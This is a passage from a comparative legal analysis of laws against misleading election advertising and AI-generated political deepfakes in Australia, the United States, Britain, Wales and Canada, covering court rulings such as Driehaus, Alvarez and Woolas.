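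The two kinds of law would also treat these advertisements differently. Under a truth law, a complainant would have to show that the Liberals had stated as fact that Carroll napped at work and that this was false. It would be hard to prove that Carroll has never fallen asleep at his desk. Under South Australia's ban, the complainant's simplest argument would be that the scene never took place and that Carroll did not consent to the video. The Liberals might reply that he does nap, so the video shows something he has done. The complainant's reading of the ban seems more natural, but no court has decided which is correct.

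Labor's Halloween advertisement would be less likely to breach a truth law, because it is mostly a prediction about what Labor's opponents would do. South Australia's ban would probably still prohibit it if the AI-generated figures were recognisable as Wilson and Pickering. Voters lose something when the law bans that kind of caricature. Roth and Gotsis (2026), in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, describe a study of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election, in which 78.3 per cent relied on humour, emotion or similar appeals and were not designed to deceive. The sample is small and foreign, but the Halloween advertisement seems similar to that majority.

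South Australia's election was apparently quieter than Victoria's, but comparing three elections cannot show whether South Australia's ban was the reason. The parties and leaders differed, and AI video tools improved greatly between the ACT's vote in 2024 and Victoria's in 2026. The Victorian examples also come from a campaigner who was looking for them, while South Australia's commission has not published the complaints it received. In the ACT, however, a truth law alone did not deter a major party from publishing a deepfake of its main opponent.

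### New South Wales and the federal parliament

New South Wales has chosen a fourth combination, a deepfake ban without a general truth law. Its parliament passed the ban in March 2026, and the 2027 state election will be the first general election held under it. The ban, section 189A, resembles South Australia's section 115B, but it covers content that AI has generated "substantially" or altered "significantly", which closes the gap for face-swapped footage. It exempts cartoons and animated drawings. A separate offence, section 189B, requires a label on any AI-generated person, event or place that a reasonable viewer would think was real.

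Section 189B could apply to advertisements that depict no identifiable person. In Tasmania, the Liberal minister Eric Abetz posted an AI-generated image of a sad child whose nativity play had supposedly been cancelled, to support what The Point called an erroneous claim about a school. A ban on simulated politicians would not cover this image because the child was not an identified person. In New South Wales, such an image would need a label if it was realistic electoral material and appeared during the election period.

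The state's opposition argued that the new offences breached the Constitution's implied freedom of political communication, and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government refused, saying the bill was already narrow enough to protect satire and legitimate opinion. The opposition had the better argument on satire, because neither offence exempts it unless it is a cartoon or animation.

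In November 2026 a petition forced the state parliament to debate a general truth law as well. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports that neither the Labor government nor the opposition committed to one. Jenny Aitchison, the minister who had introduced the deepfake ban, cited practical difficulties that a parliamentary committee had identified in 2024. Jacqui Scruby, the independent who sponsored the petition, called the arguments against reform a "bit of a cop-out". For now, a party in New South Wales can still print false claims about an opponent's tax plans, although it can't use an AI-generated version of that opponent to make them during the election period.

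The federal parliament has passed neither kind of law. Section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act bans misleading material only if it concerns the casting of a vote. In November 2024 the government introduced a bill with a general truth rule and specific provisions on deepfakes. Brookes, in *Govt's election deepfake ban to 'languish' until 2026*, reported that the main changes would not start until 2026, after the next election, although a labelling duty might have started sooner. The government and opposition voted down a committee inquiry into the bill. Parliament never debated the bill, which lapsed when the election was called in March 2025.

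The bill's deepfake rule was closer to a truth law than the state bans are, as Roth and Gotsis explain in their comparison of Australian rules.

| | South Australia, section 115B | New South Wales, section 189A | Federal bill of 2024 (lapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is depicted** | Any real person | Any real person | An election candidate |
| **Must it mislead?** | No | No | Yes, to a material extent |
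| **When it applies** | No fixed period | From the issue of the writ until 6 pm on election day | Election period |
| **Satire** | No exemption | Cartoons and animated drawings exempt | Exempt if satire is the dominant purpose |
| **Maximum penalty** | $5,000, or $10,000 for a company | $6,600 and six months in prison, or $33,000 for an organisation | $330,000 |

The federal version would be easier to defend in court, because it did not cover satire or harmless depictions. Its penalty might also have worried a major party, which a $10,000 fine is unlikely to do. But a commission would again have to judge what was misleading, which would cause delays.

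David Pocock, an independent senator who had made deepfakes of both major party leaders to show how easy it was, tried to revive the idea. His *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (Parliament of Australia, 2025) would introduce a truth rule that covers deepfakes, require labels on digitally altered material and create an Electoral Communications Panel. His second bill would let the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, order platforms to remove deepfakes shared without the depicted person's consent. Parliament had not debated the second bill by late April 2026.

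At a parliamentary committee in October 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney asked Jeff Pope, the federal electoral commissioner, about deepfakes of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash and biting the head off a puppy. According to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), Pope replied that he had no power to contain either. He could act if a deepfake of a senior government figure gave voters false instructions for completing the ballot paper, or if campaign material lacked proper authorisation.

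Pope suggested a legal duty to label deepfakes and warned that banning them entirely might breach the implied freedom. He also repeated his commission's worry about accusations of bias. A labelling duty would reduce that risk because his staff would check for a notice rather than rule on an argument about tax. But the bag of cash would still be false with a label, and a campaign that complied could keep showing it.

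### Posts outside the definition of an advertisement

All these laws depend on a definition of election advertising, and most campaign material now reaches voters in forms that don't fit it well. According to The Point, the Australian Ad Observatory's study of the 2025 federal election found that paid content made up only 3 per cent of the advertising, and that campaigns relied instead on targeted, user-generated posts, which are harder to trace. The 3 per cent figure doesn't show that paid advertising is unimportant, because it doesn't measure how many people saw each item or how much of the material was false.

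The researchers found it hard to tell genuine community groups from accounts funded by political or commercial interests. Some organisations engaged in astroturfing, posing as grassroots groups while acting for moneyed interests. Astroturfing also lets campaigners avoid some of the reporting that Meta requires for political advertisements. Some advertisers copied the names and likenesses of existing grassroots groups. The major parties made misleading claims that took each other's policies out of context, mostly on the cost of living. Trumpet of Patriots, a minor party, made unsubstantiated claims that China was preparing a ground invasion of Australia.

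In South Australia, an electoral advertisement does not have to be paid for. The Electoral Commission of South Australia defines it as an advertisement containing matter "calculated to affect the result of an election", which leaves "advertisement" undefined. A party's Facebook post qualifies. A post from a supposed residents' group might also qualify if a campaign was secretly behind it, but the complainant would have to prove the connection because the commission does not gather evidence.

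The lapsed federal bill mainly covered material that someone had paid to produce or distribute. That would have included a professionally made video that a party posted for free, but it is less clear whether it would have included a clip that a volunteer generated at home and nobody paid for. Some of the people making these clips are also outside Australia. Roth and Gotsis cite a March 2026 ABC investigation into foreign Facebook accounts that used an AI-generated Pauline Hanson, the founder of One Nation, to manipulate Australians.

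## Ohio and Minnesota: American courts strike down bans on campaign falsehoods

South Australia's Supreme Court upheld that state's ban on misleading election advertisements in 1995. Since 2007, American courts have mostly ruled the other way, against comparable laws in Washington, Minnesota, Massachusetts, Ohio and North Carolina. Ohio is the most useful case to study because its elections commission handled hundreds of complaints before a court stopped it.

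### How Ohio handled a complaint

Ohio made it a crime to spread a false statement about a candidate in order to help or defeat that candidate. The law applied only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. "Any person," including the candidate's opponent, could file a complaint with the Ohio Elections Commission.

If a complaint arrived in the 90 days before a general election, a panel of commissioners had three days, or seven with good cause, to decide whether there was probable cause to take it further. The panel did not have to hear evidence or argument and could meet without the accused, but the hearing was public and the commission had to tell the press in advance. If the panel found probable cause, the full commission held a second hearing, for which it could compel witnesses and documents. The commission needed "clear and convincing evidence"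 to find a violation, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that South Australia's commissioner applies. It could then refer the case to a county prosecutor, and a conviction could bring six months in prison or a $5,000 fine.

Much of what is known about the law in practice comes from an unusual brief that Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, submitted to the Supreme Court (Ohio Attorney General 2014). While his office defended the commission in the same case, DeWine had outside lawyers file a separate brief on his own behalf, which said that he had "serious concerns" about whether the law was constitutional.

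According to the brief, the commission found violations in 90 cases between 2001 and 2010 and dismissed another 48 after a hearing. Complainants withdrew or abandoned 112, usually after the election. The commission dismissed 260 more for lack of probable cause. It found violations in about 18 per cent of the 510 cases. South Australia's commissioner acted on about a fifth of the allegations he received in 2022, so a low success rate isn't unique to Ohio. DeWine did not point out that the commission found violations in about two-thirds of the cases it decided after a hearing.

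Some of those findings were wrong. In one case the commission ruled against a trade union by four votes to three on the day before the election. An appeals court reversed the finding a year and a half later, because the statement was ambiguous and the union's reading of it had a basis in fact. Another campaign waited almost three years for an appeals court to confirm that it had not broken the law. Most people did not appeal, because a court could not change the election result.

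The commission referred cases for prosecution only sporadically, and in many cases its finding was the only penalty. As in South Australia, campaigns had more to fear from bad publicity than from fines. But in Ohio the publicity came earlier, before anyone had decided whether the statement was false.

### The billboard that never ran

In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List (SBA List), an anti-abortion group, wanted to put up a billboard in the district of Democratic congressman Steven Driehaus. Courthouse News' *Sixth Circuit Unravels Ohio Ban on Political Lies* reports that the billboard would have begun "Shame on Steven Driehaus!" and accused him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

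The accusation depended on how one read the Act. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case* reports that Driehaus himself had criticised the bill for not preventing federal money from funding abortions. He had said he would not vote for it without an amendment, but he later voted for it without one.

Driehaus threatened legal action, and the billboard company refused to display the message, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. He also complained to the commission about a press release that made the same claim, and a panel found probable cause. Lawyers then gave notice that they would question three of the group's officials under oath, and sent the group and its allies extensive document requests.

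SBA List sued in federal court. So did the Coalition Opposed to Additional Spending and Taxes (COAST), which wanted to make a similar accusation in a mass email. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew his complaint, so the full commission never ruled on it.

The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit because they saw no credible threat that Ohio would enforce the law against the groups. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 16 June 2014. Its decision concerned standing, which requires anyone who sues to have an actual or imminent injury. SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* reports that the Court found standing because the groups had described specific statements they planned to make, the law arguably banned those statements, and one of the groups had already faced a complaint.

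The justices let speakers challenge a law of this kind before anyone prosecuted them, but they did not strike down Ohio's law, as KFF Health News stressed at the time. SBA List's lawyer predicted that similar laws in more than a dozen other states would fall.

### What *United States v. Alvarez* changed

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, had upheld an earlier version of the state's law in 1991, reasoning that deliberate lies deserve no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court undermined that reasoning in 2012 in a case unrelated to elections. Xavier Alvarez had falsely announced that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such claims a crime. Six of the nine justices found that the Act violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, but they disagreed about the test to apply.

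Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, wrote for a plurality of four. He accepted that governments can punish falsehoods that cause a legally recognised harm, as fraud and defamation do. But he argued that if they could punish falsehood alone, they could list subjects on which lying was illegal, with no clear limit. He preferred answering lies with counter-speech: "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." The government could, for example, publish an online database of people who had really won medals.

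Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, also found the Stolen Valor Act unconstitutional, but under a more flexible test known as intermediate scrutiny. He weighed the law's likely harm to speech against the importance of its aims and how well it would achieve them, and considered whether a less restrictive law would do.

Breyer had doubts about laws against campaign falsehoods, though their supporters sometimes rely on his test. He recognised that a political lie is more likely than other lies to change what people do, for instance by winning a vote, but warned that a prosecution could change the result of an election and so could more easily lead to censorship.

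The three dissenters in *United States v. Alvarez* would have upheld the Act. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that it posed "no risk at all that valuable speech will be suppressed", and Alvarez's own lawyer could not name any truthful speech that it might deter. That argument is much weaker for a campaign law. Anyone can check a list of medal winners, but SBA List and Driehaus disagreed about what a vote for a long and complicated bill amounted to.

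### Why the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's law

A federal trial judge struck down Ohio's law in 2014, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in February 2016. Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, applied strict scrutiny, the test American courts use for most laws that restrict speech based on its content. Such a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Cole accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest, but gave five reasons why Ohio's law was badly designed to protect them.

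The complaint process was poorly timed for elections. A complaint filed outside the fast-track period could wait six months, and even a fast-tracked one might not reach a final decision before the vote. Meanwhile, a preliminary finding could seriously damage a campaign.

Ohio also had no way to screen out frivolous complaints. Even if a complaint was plainly about an opinion, the panel had to hold a hearing and the accused had to respond. The commission could make a frivolous complainant pay costs, but only after a probable-cause finding or a full hearing.

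The law was also too broad because it covered every false statement about a candidate, however trivial. Lying about a candidate's shoe size to influence an election was as much an offence as lying about their vote on health care. South Australia avoids this problem by requiring an advertisement to mislead "to a material extent".

Anyone who posted, published or circulated a false statement could also face a hearing under the law, including the company that was supposed to put up SBA List's billboard. Cole thought it made no sense to prosecute a billboard executive "who was simply the messenger".

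His last objection was that the law covered both too much and too little. A probable-cause finding could harm a truthful campaign, yet the law could fail to punish liars in time to help their victims.

A legislature could fix most of these defects by requiring that a falsehood be material, exempting billboard companies and letting a lawyer reject hopeless complaints. The version that the Sixth Circuit upheld in 1991 had no probable-cause findings, and Cole acknowledged that this alleviated some of the problems. He also noted that the commission's lawyers had argued for intermediate scrutiny and never addressed the case for strict scrutiny, so they didn't give the law the best possible defence. The timing problem is harder to fix, because a ruling careful enough to be fair to the accused is likely to arrive after the election.

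### Minnesota's ban on false claims about ballot questions

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, had already gone further. Minnesota had punished defamatory statements about candidates since 1893, and in 1988 it added a ban on knowing or reckless falsehoods about ballot questions. Two small groups that opposed school-funding proposals challenged the 1988 ban. Under a procedure modelled on Ohio's, anyone could complain to the state's Office of Administrative Hearings. A judge there decided whether there was probable cause, and a panel of three could impose a penalty of up to $5,000.

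Beam (2014), in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, held that *Alvarez* did not settle the level of scrutiny because that case wasn't about political speech. Political speech gets strict scrutiny, and Beam thought no amount of narrowing would save this law. The state had not shown that lies about ballot questions were a serious problem, and he refused to accept "common sense" as a substitute for evidence. Nor had the state shown that counter-speech wouldn't work, and Beam wrote that "the citizenry, not the government, should be the monitor of falseness".

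The county attorneys defending the law replied that counter-speech can't effectively answer targeted messages sent to voters at the end of a campaign. The trial judge had added that counter-speech may fail when one side is so outmatched that few people hear its answer. Beam responded that the law would do no better, because an opponent could file a complaint just before the vote and leave the accused no chance to clear their name.

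Opponents of a $25.6 million school bond had to defend their campaign material even though every complaint against it was rightly dismissed. The bond's supporters had complained about 17 statements. A judge dismissed 14 at the outset, and after a month-long process a panel dismissed the other three, which were true, were opinions or fell outside the law.

Beam also found that the law covered too little, because it exempted the news media. A newspaper could print a false claim in an editorial without risk, while a local group that paid to print the same claim could face prosecution. This argument seems weaker than the others, because legislatures have good reasons to keep officials out of newsrooms and a law without the exemption would restrict even more speech.

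### Three related rulings

| State | Case | What the law banned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | *Rickert* (2007) | False political statements made knowingly or recklessly, even if they defamed nobody | The state's highest court struck it down. |
| Massachusetts | *Lucas* (2015) | False statements, in a law similar to Ohio's | The state's highest court struck it down. |
| North Carolina | *Grimmett* (2023) | "Derogatory" reports about a candidate, made with knowledge that they were false or reckless disregard for the truth | A federal appeals court found a likely First Amendment violation and returned the case to the trial court. |

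The North Carolina case began with the 2020 race for state attorney general. Josh Stein, who won, ran a television advertisement that his opponent asked election officials to investigate. In 2021, Courthouse News reports, a district attorney asked the State Bureau of Investigation to look into the advertisement under a law about 90 years old. Stein's campaign committee and others then sued to stop any prosecution.

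In *Juliette Grimmett v. Nancy Freeman* (2023), the Fourth Circuit sided with them. The court was concerned that the law might reach true statements, but also held that it would be flawed even if it covered only false ones. According to the ABA Journal, the judges objected that speakers could "lie with impunity about businesspeople, celebrities, purely private citizens" but not about candidates. Courts could strike down almost any law written specifically for elections on the same grounds.

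### How much speech did these laws suppress?

The clearest documented case of withheld speech is the billboard, which a company refused to run after a politician threatened legal action under a law that could have made the company liable. COAST's email is a second example, although the evidence for it comes from a group that was suing. The Cato Institute's *Ohio's Truth Ministry vs. Cato's Truthiness Brief* says the law kept both SBA List and COAST from criticising Driehaus as they wished. Cato, a libertarian think tank, took a side in the case, and its description needs some qualifying because SBA List did publish its accusation in a press release.

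The Minnesota groups said the ban on ballot-question falsehoods had inhibited them, and the Eighth Circuit accepted that holding back was "objectively reasonable". But that is the test for standing, which depends on whether a speaker has good reason to be afraid, so a court can find that a law chills speech without measuring how much anyone withheld.

DeWine's evidence was indirect. He argued that campaigns timed their complaints to do the most damage, and pointed to 21 complaints about ballot-issue statements in 2010 and 2011. Sixteen of them appear to have reached a panel within a week of the election. The 112 abandoned cases also fit his theory, because a complainant who wanted only publicity would lose interest after the vote.

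Both patterns also have innocent explanations. Campaigns advertise most heavily in the last week, so honest complaints would peak then too. A candidate who has just lost, as Driehaus had, may see no point in continuing with a complaint. Still, Hooper and Weatherill admitted to tactical complaints in South Australia, where the process is gentler, so DeWine was probably right that some Ohio campaigns filed them too.

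Even if he was right, the complaints concerned statements that people had already made. They show that speaking could be expensive. Some people, especially those without a lawyer, probably decided not to risk it, but no one can count them from the commission's files. Neither DeWine's brief nor the appeals court opinions in the Ohio and Minnesota cases rely on a survey or experiment designed to find out how many there were.

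Withheld speech is hard to measure because it usually leaves no record. Campaigns have little reason to announce that they dropped a claim, and groups that sue have an incentive to say they were afraid to speak. Researchers could compare Ohio's campaign advertisements before and after the 2014 injunction with those in states whose laws didn't change. But if there were fewer negative claims while the law was in force, that could mean fewer lies, as the law intended, or fewer true accusations, which would be a chilling effect. Researchers would have to check each claim to tell the difference, including claims that were drafted but never published.

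The courts demanded stronger evidence that lies damage elections than that complaints deter speech. Beam rejected common sense as proof of the damage to elections, but relied on much the same kind of reasoning to conclude that complaints deter speech. American law supports this approach, since the government has to justify restricting speech. As a result, though, the rulings are better evidence that such laws can be abused than that they silenced many people.

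### Could a narrower law survive?

Defenders of such laws often point to defamation law. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official can win damages for a defamatory statement only by proving "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not they acted out of spite. Defenders argue that if defamation law can punish political lies on these terms, an election law with the same safeguard should be acceptable.

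But the laws in Ohio, Minnesota and Washington already required proof of actual malice, which protects an honest speaker from losing the case. Beam explained that this did not help enough because an opponent can file a complaint whatever the speaker believed, and the speaker must then spend the last days of the campaign answering it.

A narrower law might follow defamation law more closely. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mainly by law professors, argued that laws aimed only at knowing or reckless libels of candidates are generally constitutional, although broader bans on campaign lies are not. Libel damages a person's reputation, so such a law would punish a recognised harm and not falsehood alone. The post defended a trial judge's ruling in favour of North Carolina's law, but the Fourth Circuit later disagreed with that judge.

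Driehaus also sued SBA List for libel, but the Sixth Circuit threw out his claim in 2015. According to the Election Law Blog, the judges held that the group's statements probably weren't false, and that there wasn't enough evidence that it had knowingly lied. In 2010, Ohio's panel had found probable cause that the same accusation broke the state's false-statement law. The libel courts examined the accusation more carefully, but the Sixth Circuit's ruling came more than four years after the election.

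A state could instead ban only knowing falsehoods about voting itself, such as the wrong polling date. In 2018 the Supreme Court wrote that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Minnesota passed a law that seemed to meet that standard. In the 60 days before an election, it banned statements that the speaker knew to be materially false and intended to stop someone from voting.

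The Minnesota Voters Alliance challenged that law because it wanted to say that felons still serving their sentences cannot vote. A state statute lets them vote once they leave prison, but the Alliance thinks the state constitution does not. According to the state's brief, *MVA v Ellison Ellison Brief* (2023), the trial court held that the law did not apply to people who believed what they were saying. Democracy Docket's *Minnesota Law Prohibiting Election Disinformation and Voter Intimidation Upheld by Federal Judge* reports, however, that the Anoka County attorney's office called the claims verifiably false, "as Plaintiffs well know". So the group had to defend its sincerity in court despite the law's strict knowledge requirement.

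In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) ruled for the Alliance in August. He held that the law, unlike a fraud law, applied even if nobody relied on the false statement and suffered for it. It also covered only one side of the problem, since it banned telling eligible people that they couldn't vote but not telling 16-year-olds that they could. And the state had an obvious alternative, which was to call or text every felon under supervision about their rights, since it already had their names and contact details.

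This ruling is a serious setback for narrow laws, though its immediate effect is limited. The court ordered a preliminary injunction for the Alliance and its members, who had a real legal argument. Someone who invents a polling date has no such argument, and officials may not know which voters received the message. But Stras also wrote that false statements about voting have never been a traditional category of unprotected speech, and that reasoning would also apply to an invented date.

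The law most likely to survive in an American court would probably punish only knowing lies that caused a specific harm, exempt intermediaries, and let only the victim or a public official bring a case. It would also allow no public finding before a full hearing. Such a law might deter some liars, but it would rarely correct a lie before people voted.

### What AI changes about the courts' objections

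None of the appeals court opinions in the Ohio and Minnesota cases discusses AI, but some of their objections would be weaker against a law that covered only deepfakes. Ohio's commission had to interpret what a vote for a health care bill meant. Whether a candidate said the words in a video is more a question of fact, closer to whether Alvarez had a medal. The objection that a law covers trivial falsehoods would also be weaker, since few people would fake a video about something as minor as a candidate's shoe size.

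It is also easier to prove that the person who made a fake knew it was false. Someone who generates a video of a candidate taking a bribe can hardly claim to have thought it was a real recording. An actual-malice rule would still protect people who share the video in good faith. None of this helps with AI-generated text, which can make the same ambiguous claims as a leaflet in far more versions.

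AI strengthens the timing objection. Ohio's three-day hearing, already too fast to be fair, would still be too slow for a clip made in five minutes and posted on the eve of the vote. Frivolous complaints would also be a bigger problem, because a campaign could use the same tools to draft hundreds of them. A politician could also complain that an authentic recording was a deepfake. Under Ohio's procedure, a panel might have found probable cause without hearing any evidence, giving official support to a false denial.

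Intermediaries are a harder problem than they were in 2016. The billboard company Cole discussed was an unnecessary target, because everyone knew who had written the message. If an anonymous account posts a deepfake, there may be nobody to hold liable unless the law also covers platforms. Punishing platforms would invite Cole's objection, and Section 230 may block it anyway.

The case for counter-speech is weaker than when Beam wrote. A candidate can't answer a personalised message that only one voter received, and a denial may not persuade people who think they saw the event themselves. But Beam's reply to the state still has force, because a commission can't rule on a message it hasn't seen.

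## Britain and Canada: offences limited to false statements about candidates

Ohio made it a crime to tell almost any deliberate lie about a candidate. Britain has a narrower offence, which Parliament first created in 1895. Section 106 of the *Representation of the People Act 1983* covers anyone who, to affect a candidate's chances, makes or spreads a false factual claim about that candidate's "personal character or conduct". Lies about a party's tax plans and most lies about a candidate's politics are legal.

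In another respect the British law is stricter than Ohio's, which punished only knowing or reckless falsehoods. In Britain the speaker is guilty unless they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to, so an honest but careless mistake can be a crime. The usual penalty is a fine, which can be small. Press Gazette's *The law, the election and thumping voters* (2001) reports that a journalist who falsely claimed online that a candidate was gay paid £250.

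A candidate can also ask a court to stop the claim from spreading. According to Local Government Lawyer, English courts won't normally block a publication in advance if the publisher intends to prove it true. Under section 106, however, a candidate needs only prima facie proof that the statement is false to get a temporary order against repeating it, meaning evidence that would be enough if nobody contradicted it.

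### Where personal conduct ends

The High Court's *R (Woolas) v Parliamentary Election Court* (2010) gives the fullest account of the line between personal and political statements, and reviews more than a century of cases. During the Boer War, opponents accused an MP of taking the Boers' side, and the court treated that as political. A Scottish judge reached the same conclusion in 1979 about a claim that an MP had let his mail pile up in the House of Commons post room. But a judge in 1896 thought it would be an offence to say falsely that a teetotal candidate had drunk a glass of sherry.

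The High Court held that a statement must be either personal or political, not both. Claims about a candidate's family, religion, sex life, business or finances are generally personal. A claim that implies a candidate is a hypocrite because of a political position is political. An accusation of corruption is personal, even if the alleged corruption took place in public office, because it means the candidate is dishonest and has committed a crime.

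This protects candidates from a lie about sherry but not from one about how they voted, which most voters would probably care about more. The court explained that Parliament trusted voters to discount unfounded political attacks but thought they couldn't tell whether personal ones were true. That reasoning made sense when a candidate could answer a political lie by pointing to the public record, but it works less well for deepfakes. A realistic video of a candidate promising to abolish the state pension would probably fall outside section 106, because it concerns her political position.

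### The Woolas case

Phil Woolas, a Labour immigration minister, won the seat of Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes in May 2010. His campaign had published three leaflets about Elwyn Watkins, the Liberal Democrat who came second. One said Watkins had "reneged on his promise to live in the constituency". Another, made to look like a local newspaper, said he had tried to woo the extremist vote, and printed the claim beside a photograph of demonstrators with a placard calling for beheadings. The third said he had refused to condemn extremists threatening to kill Woolas.

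Watkins challenged the result in an election court, a special court of two judges. He complained about five statements and proved his case on three. The judges asked how an ordinary reader in the constituency would understand the leaflets, both what they said and what they implied. They found that Woolas had not believed the two claims about extremists. On the claim about a broken promise, they found only that his team had no reasonable grounds for it.

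The law automatically voided the election and barred Woolas from the House of Commons for three years. Unlike a challenger in South Australia, Watkins did not have to show that the leaflets had changed the result.

Woolas asked the High Court to review the ruling. One judge refused, but a panel of three agreed to hear him and decided, for the first time, that the High Court could correct an election court's mistakes of law. It overturned the finding about the broken promise, because where a candidate lives is a political matter, but upheld the other two. The judges wrote that saying Watkins courted "extremists" would have been political exaggeration, but that the leaflet accused him of condoning crime by saying he had courted people who advocated violence.

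The judges also held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect a statement the publisher knows is false, which is nearly the opposite of the American position.

| Date | Step | Days after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2010 | Watkins files his petition | 21 |
| 13–16 September | Trial | 130–133 |
| 5 November | Election court voids the result | 183 |
| 16–17 November | High Court hearing | 194–195 |
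| 3 December | High Court upholds the outcome | 211 |
| 13 January 2011 | By-election | 252 |

The final ruling came seven months after the vote, even though nobody had to trace an anonymous author or examine a recording. The case concerned printed leaflets, and Woolas accepted responsibility for them.

### Does the threat of losing a seat deter lies?

The Woolas case is weak evidence that severe penalties fail to deter false statements. Losing a seat is a far heavier penalty than South Australia's $5,000 fine, and the risk of it did not stop Woolas, but in 2010 hardly anyone had reason to expect it. The High Court counted only seven successful petitions since 1918, and the last substantial case on the distinction between personal and political statements dated from 1911. Candidates have had more reason to worry since Woolas lost his seat, but there seems to be no study of whether they lie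 less.

The bigger weakness is that voiding an election punishes only a winner, since a candidate who lies and loses has no seat to give up. A candidate who expects to lose narrowly may even find it rational to lie, if the chance of winning seems worth the risk of a fine and a three-year ban. The party risks less because it can replace the candidate. Labour won the Oldham by-election with a new one, and Watkins came second again.

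The remedy does give voters another chance to choose without the lie, which a fine can't do. It is also fairly hard for outsiders to abuse. If a candidate's supporter breaks section 106 without approval from the candidate or the candidate's official election agent, the result normally stands unless the lie secured the victory or materially helped it. Without this rule, anyone could sabotage a rival by publishing lies on the rival's behalf.

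### British and Welsh proposals in 2026

In October 2025 a fake video claimed that George Freeman, a Conservative MP, was defecting to Reform UK. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reports that Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. Section 106 would have been little help to him, because no general election was under way and changing parties is political conduct.

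Several members of the House of Lords wanted to ban AI-generated fakes of politicians through the Representation of the People Bill, a broad elections bill that would also lower the voting age to 16. The government refused at the end of November 2026, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) shows that the Commons considered the amended bill on 2 September, and the bill was still before the Lords when the government refused.

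Their reason is only partly convincing. Freeman and Reform UK both knew whether he had changed parties, so nobody needed software to find out. One of the peers, Ayesha Hazarika, also cited a fake video in which Ireland's Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the presidential race. Officials could check whether she had withdrawn as easily, and section 106 already makes it an offence to knowingly publish a false report of a candidate's withdrawal in order to help another candidate. The ministers' objection is much stronger for a recording of a private conversation.

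Wales has committed in law to a broader ban. The Welsh parliament passed an Act that requires ministers to ban false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect a candidate's election (Senedd Cymru, 2026). The duty took effect on 27 June 2026. It isn't limited to statements about personal character, so the eventual offence could be nearly as broad as South Australia's.

Almost everything else is undecided. Ministers may choose whether to cover misleading statements as well as false ones, whether the offence requires knowledge or recklessness, how long before an election the ban applies, and whether it applies only to certain people. The Senedd's standards committee had proposed an offence only for candidates and their agents, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Deliberate deception should be offence for Senedd politicians and election candidates*. That version would be easier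 to enforce but would not cover anonymous deepfakes.

The Caerphilly Observer reports that the Welsh Government thought it "not feasible" to have a ban ready for the May 2026 election. Gwawr and Deans write in *Law to make it illegal to lie in Welsh elections passed* that the ban could start in 2030 at the earliest.

### Canada drops a word and loses an offence

Canada's section 91 once resembled section 106, except that the speaker had to know the statement was false. In December 2018 Parliament replaced the phrase about personal character with a list. According to Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*, the new version banned false claims that a candidate or other party figure had broken the law, faced a charge or was under investigation, as well as false claims about matters such as citizenship. A list is easier to apply,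 because a court doesn't have to decide what counts as personal.

But the same amendment removed the word "knowingly". The speaker still had to intend to affect the election, though an honest voter who repeats a false story about a candidate may well intend that. According to Lawfare, the maximum penalties were a $50,000 fine or five years in prison.

The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a free-speech charity, challenged section 91. The government argued that the offence still implicitly required speakers to know their statement was false, but Justice Breese Davies of the Ontario Superior Court struck it down in February 2021, ruling that it unreasonably limited freedom of expression (McCarthy Tétrault, *Ontario court strikes down “false statements” prohibition in federal election law*, 2021). Britain's law also punishes some honest mistakes, but it allows a defence of reasonable belief,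 which section 91 did not.

Parliament fixed the defect easily, restoring the knowledge requirement that June through a budget bill, before the next general election. The ruling isn't evidence that Canadian courts would reject every ban on campaign lies, but it came from a trial court, and no higher court has reviewed the repaired section.

Section 91 can cover a deepfake that makes one of the listed claims, but not one in which a party leader announces an invented policy. The older impersonation offence did not clearly cover an invented policy announcement either. BetaKit's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* explains that the offence applied to people who falsely presented themselves or someone else as, for example, a candidate, but not to someone who manipulated a leader's voice.

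Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), which received royal assent on 18 June, closes that gap. Its new section 480.1 makes it an offence to create or distribute, with intent to mislead, an image or imitation voice that people are likely to mistake for a candidate's. The offence also covers any audio recording that "falsely represents anything said" by the candidate. The section protects party leaders and election officials too, and applies outside Canada. Obvious parody or satire is exempt, but the accused has to prove that the exemption applies.

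The section never mentions AI. Someone who splices a real speech to reverse its meaning could commit the same offence as someone who clones a voice, and a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove which tool they used.

### An anonymous confession two days before the vote

Suppose that two days before an election, an anonymous account posts an AI-generated recording in which a candidate appears to admit taking a bribe from a property developer. She denies everything.

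| | Britain, section 106 | Canada, section 91 | Canada, section 480.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What must be false** | That she took a bribe, or perhaps that she confessed to one | That she committed an offence | That she spoke the words |
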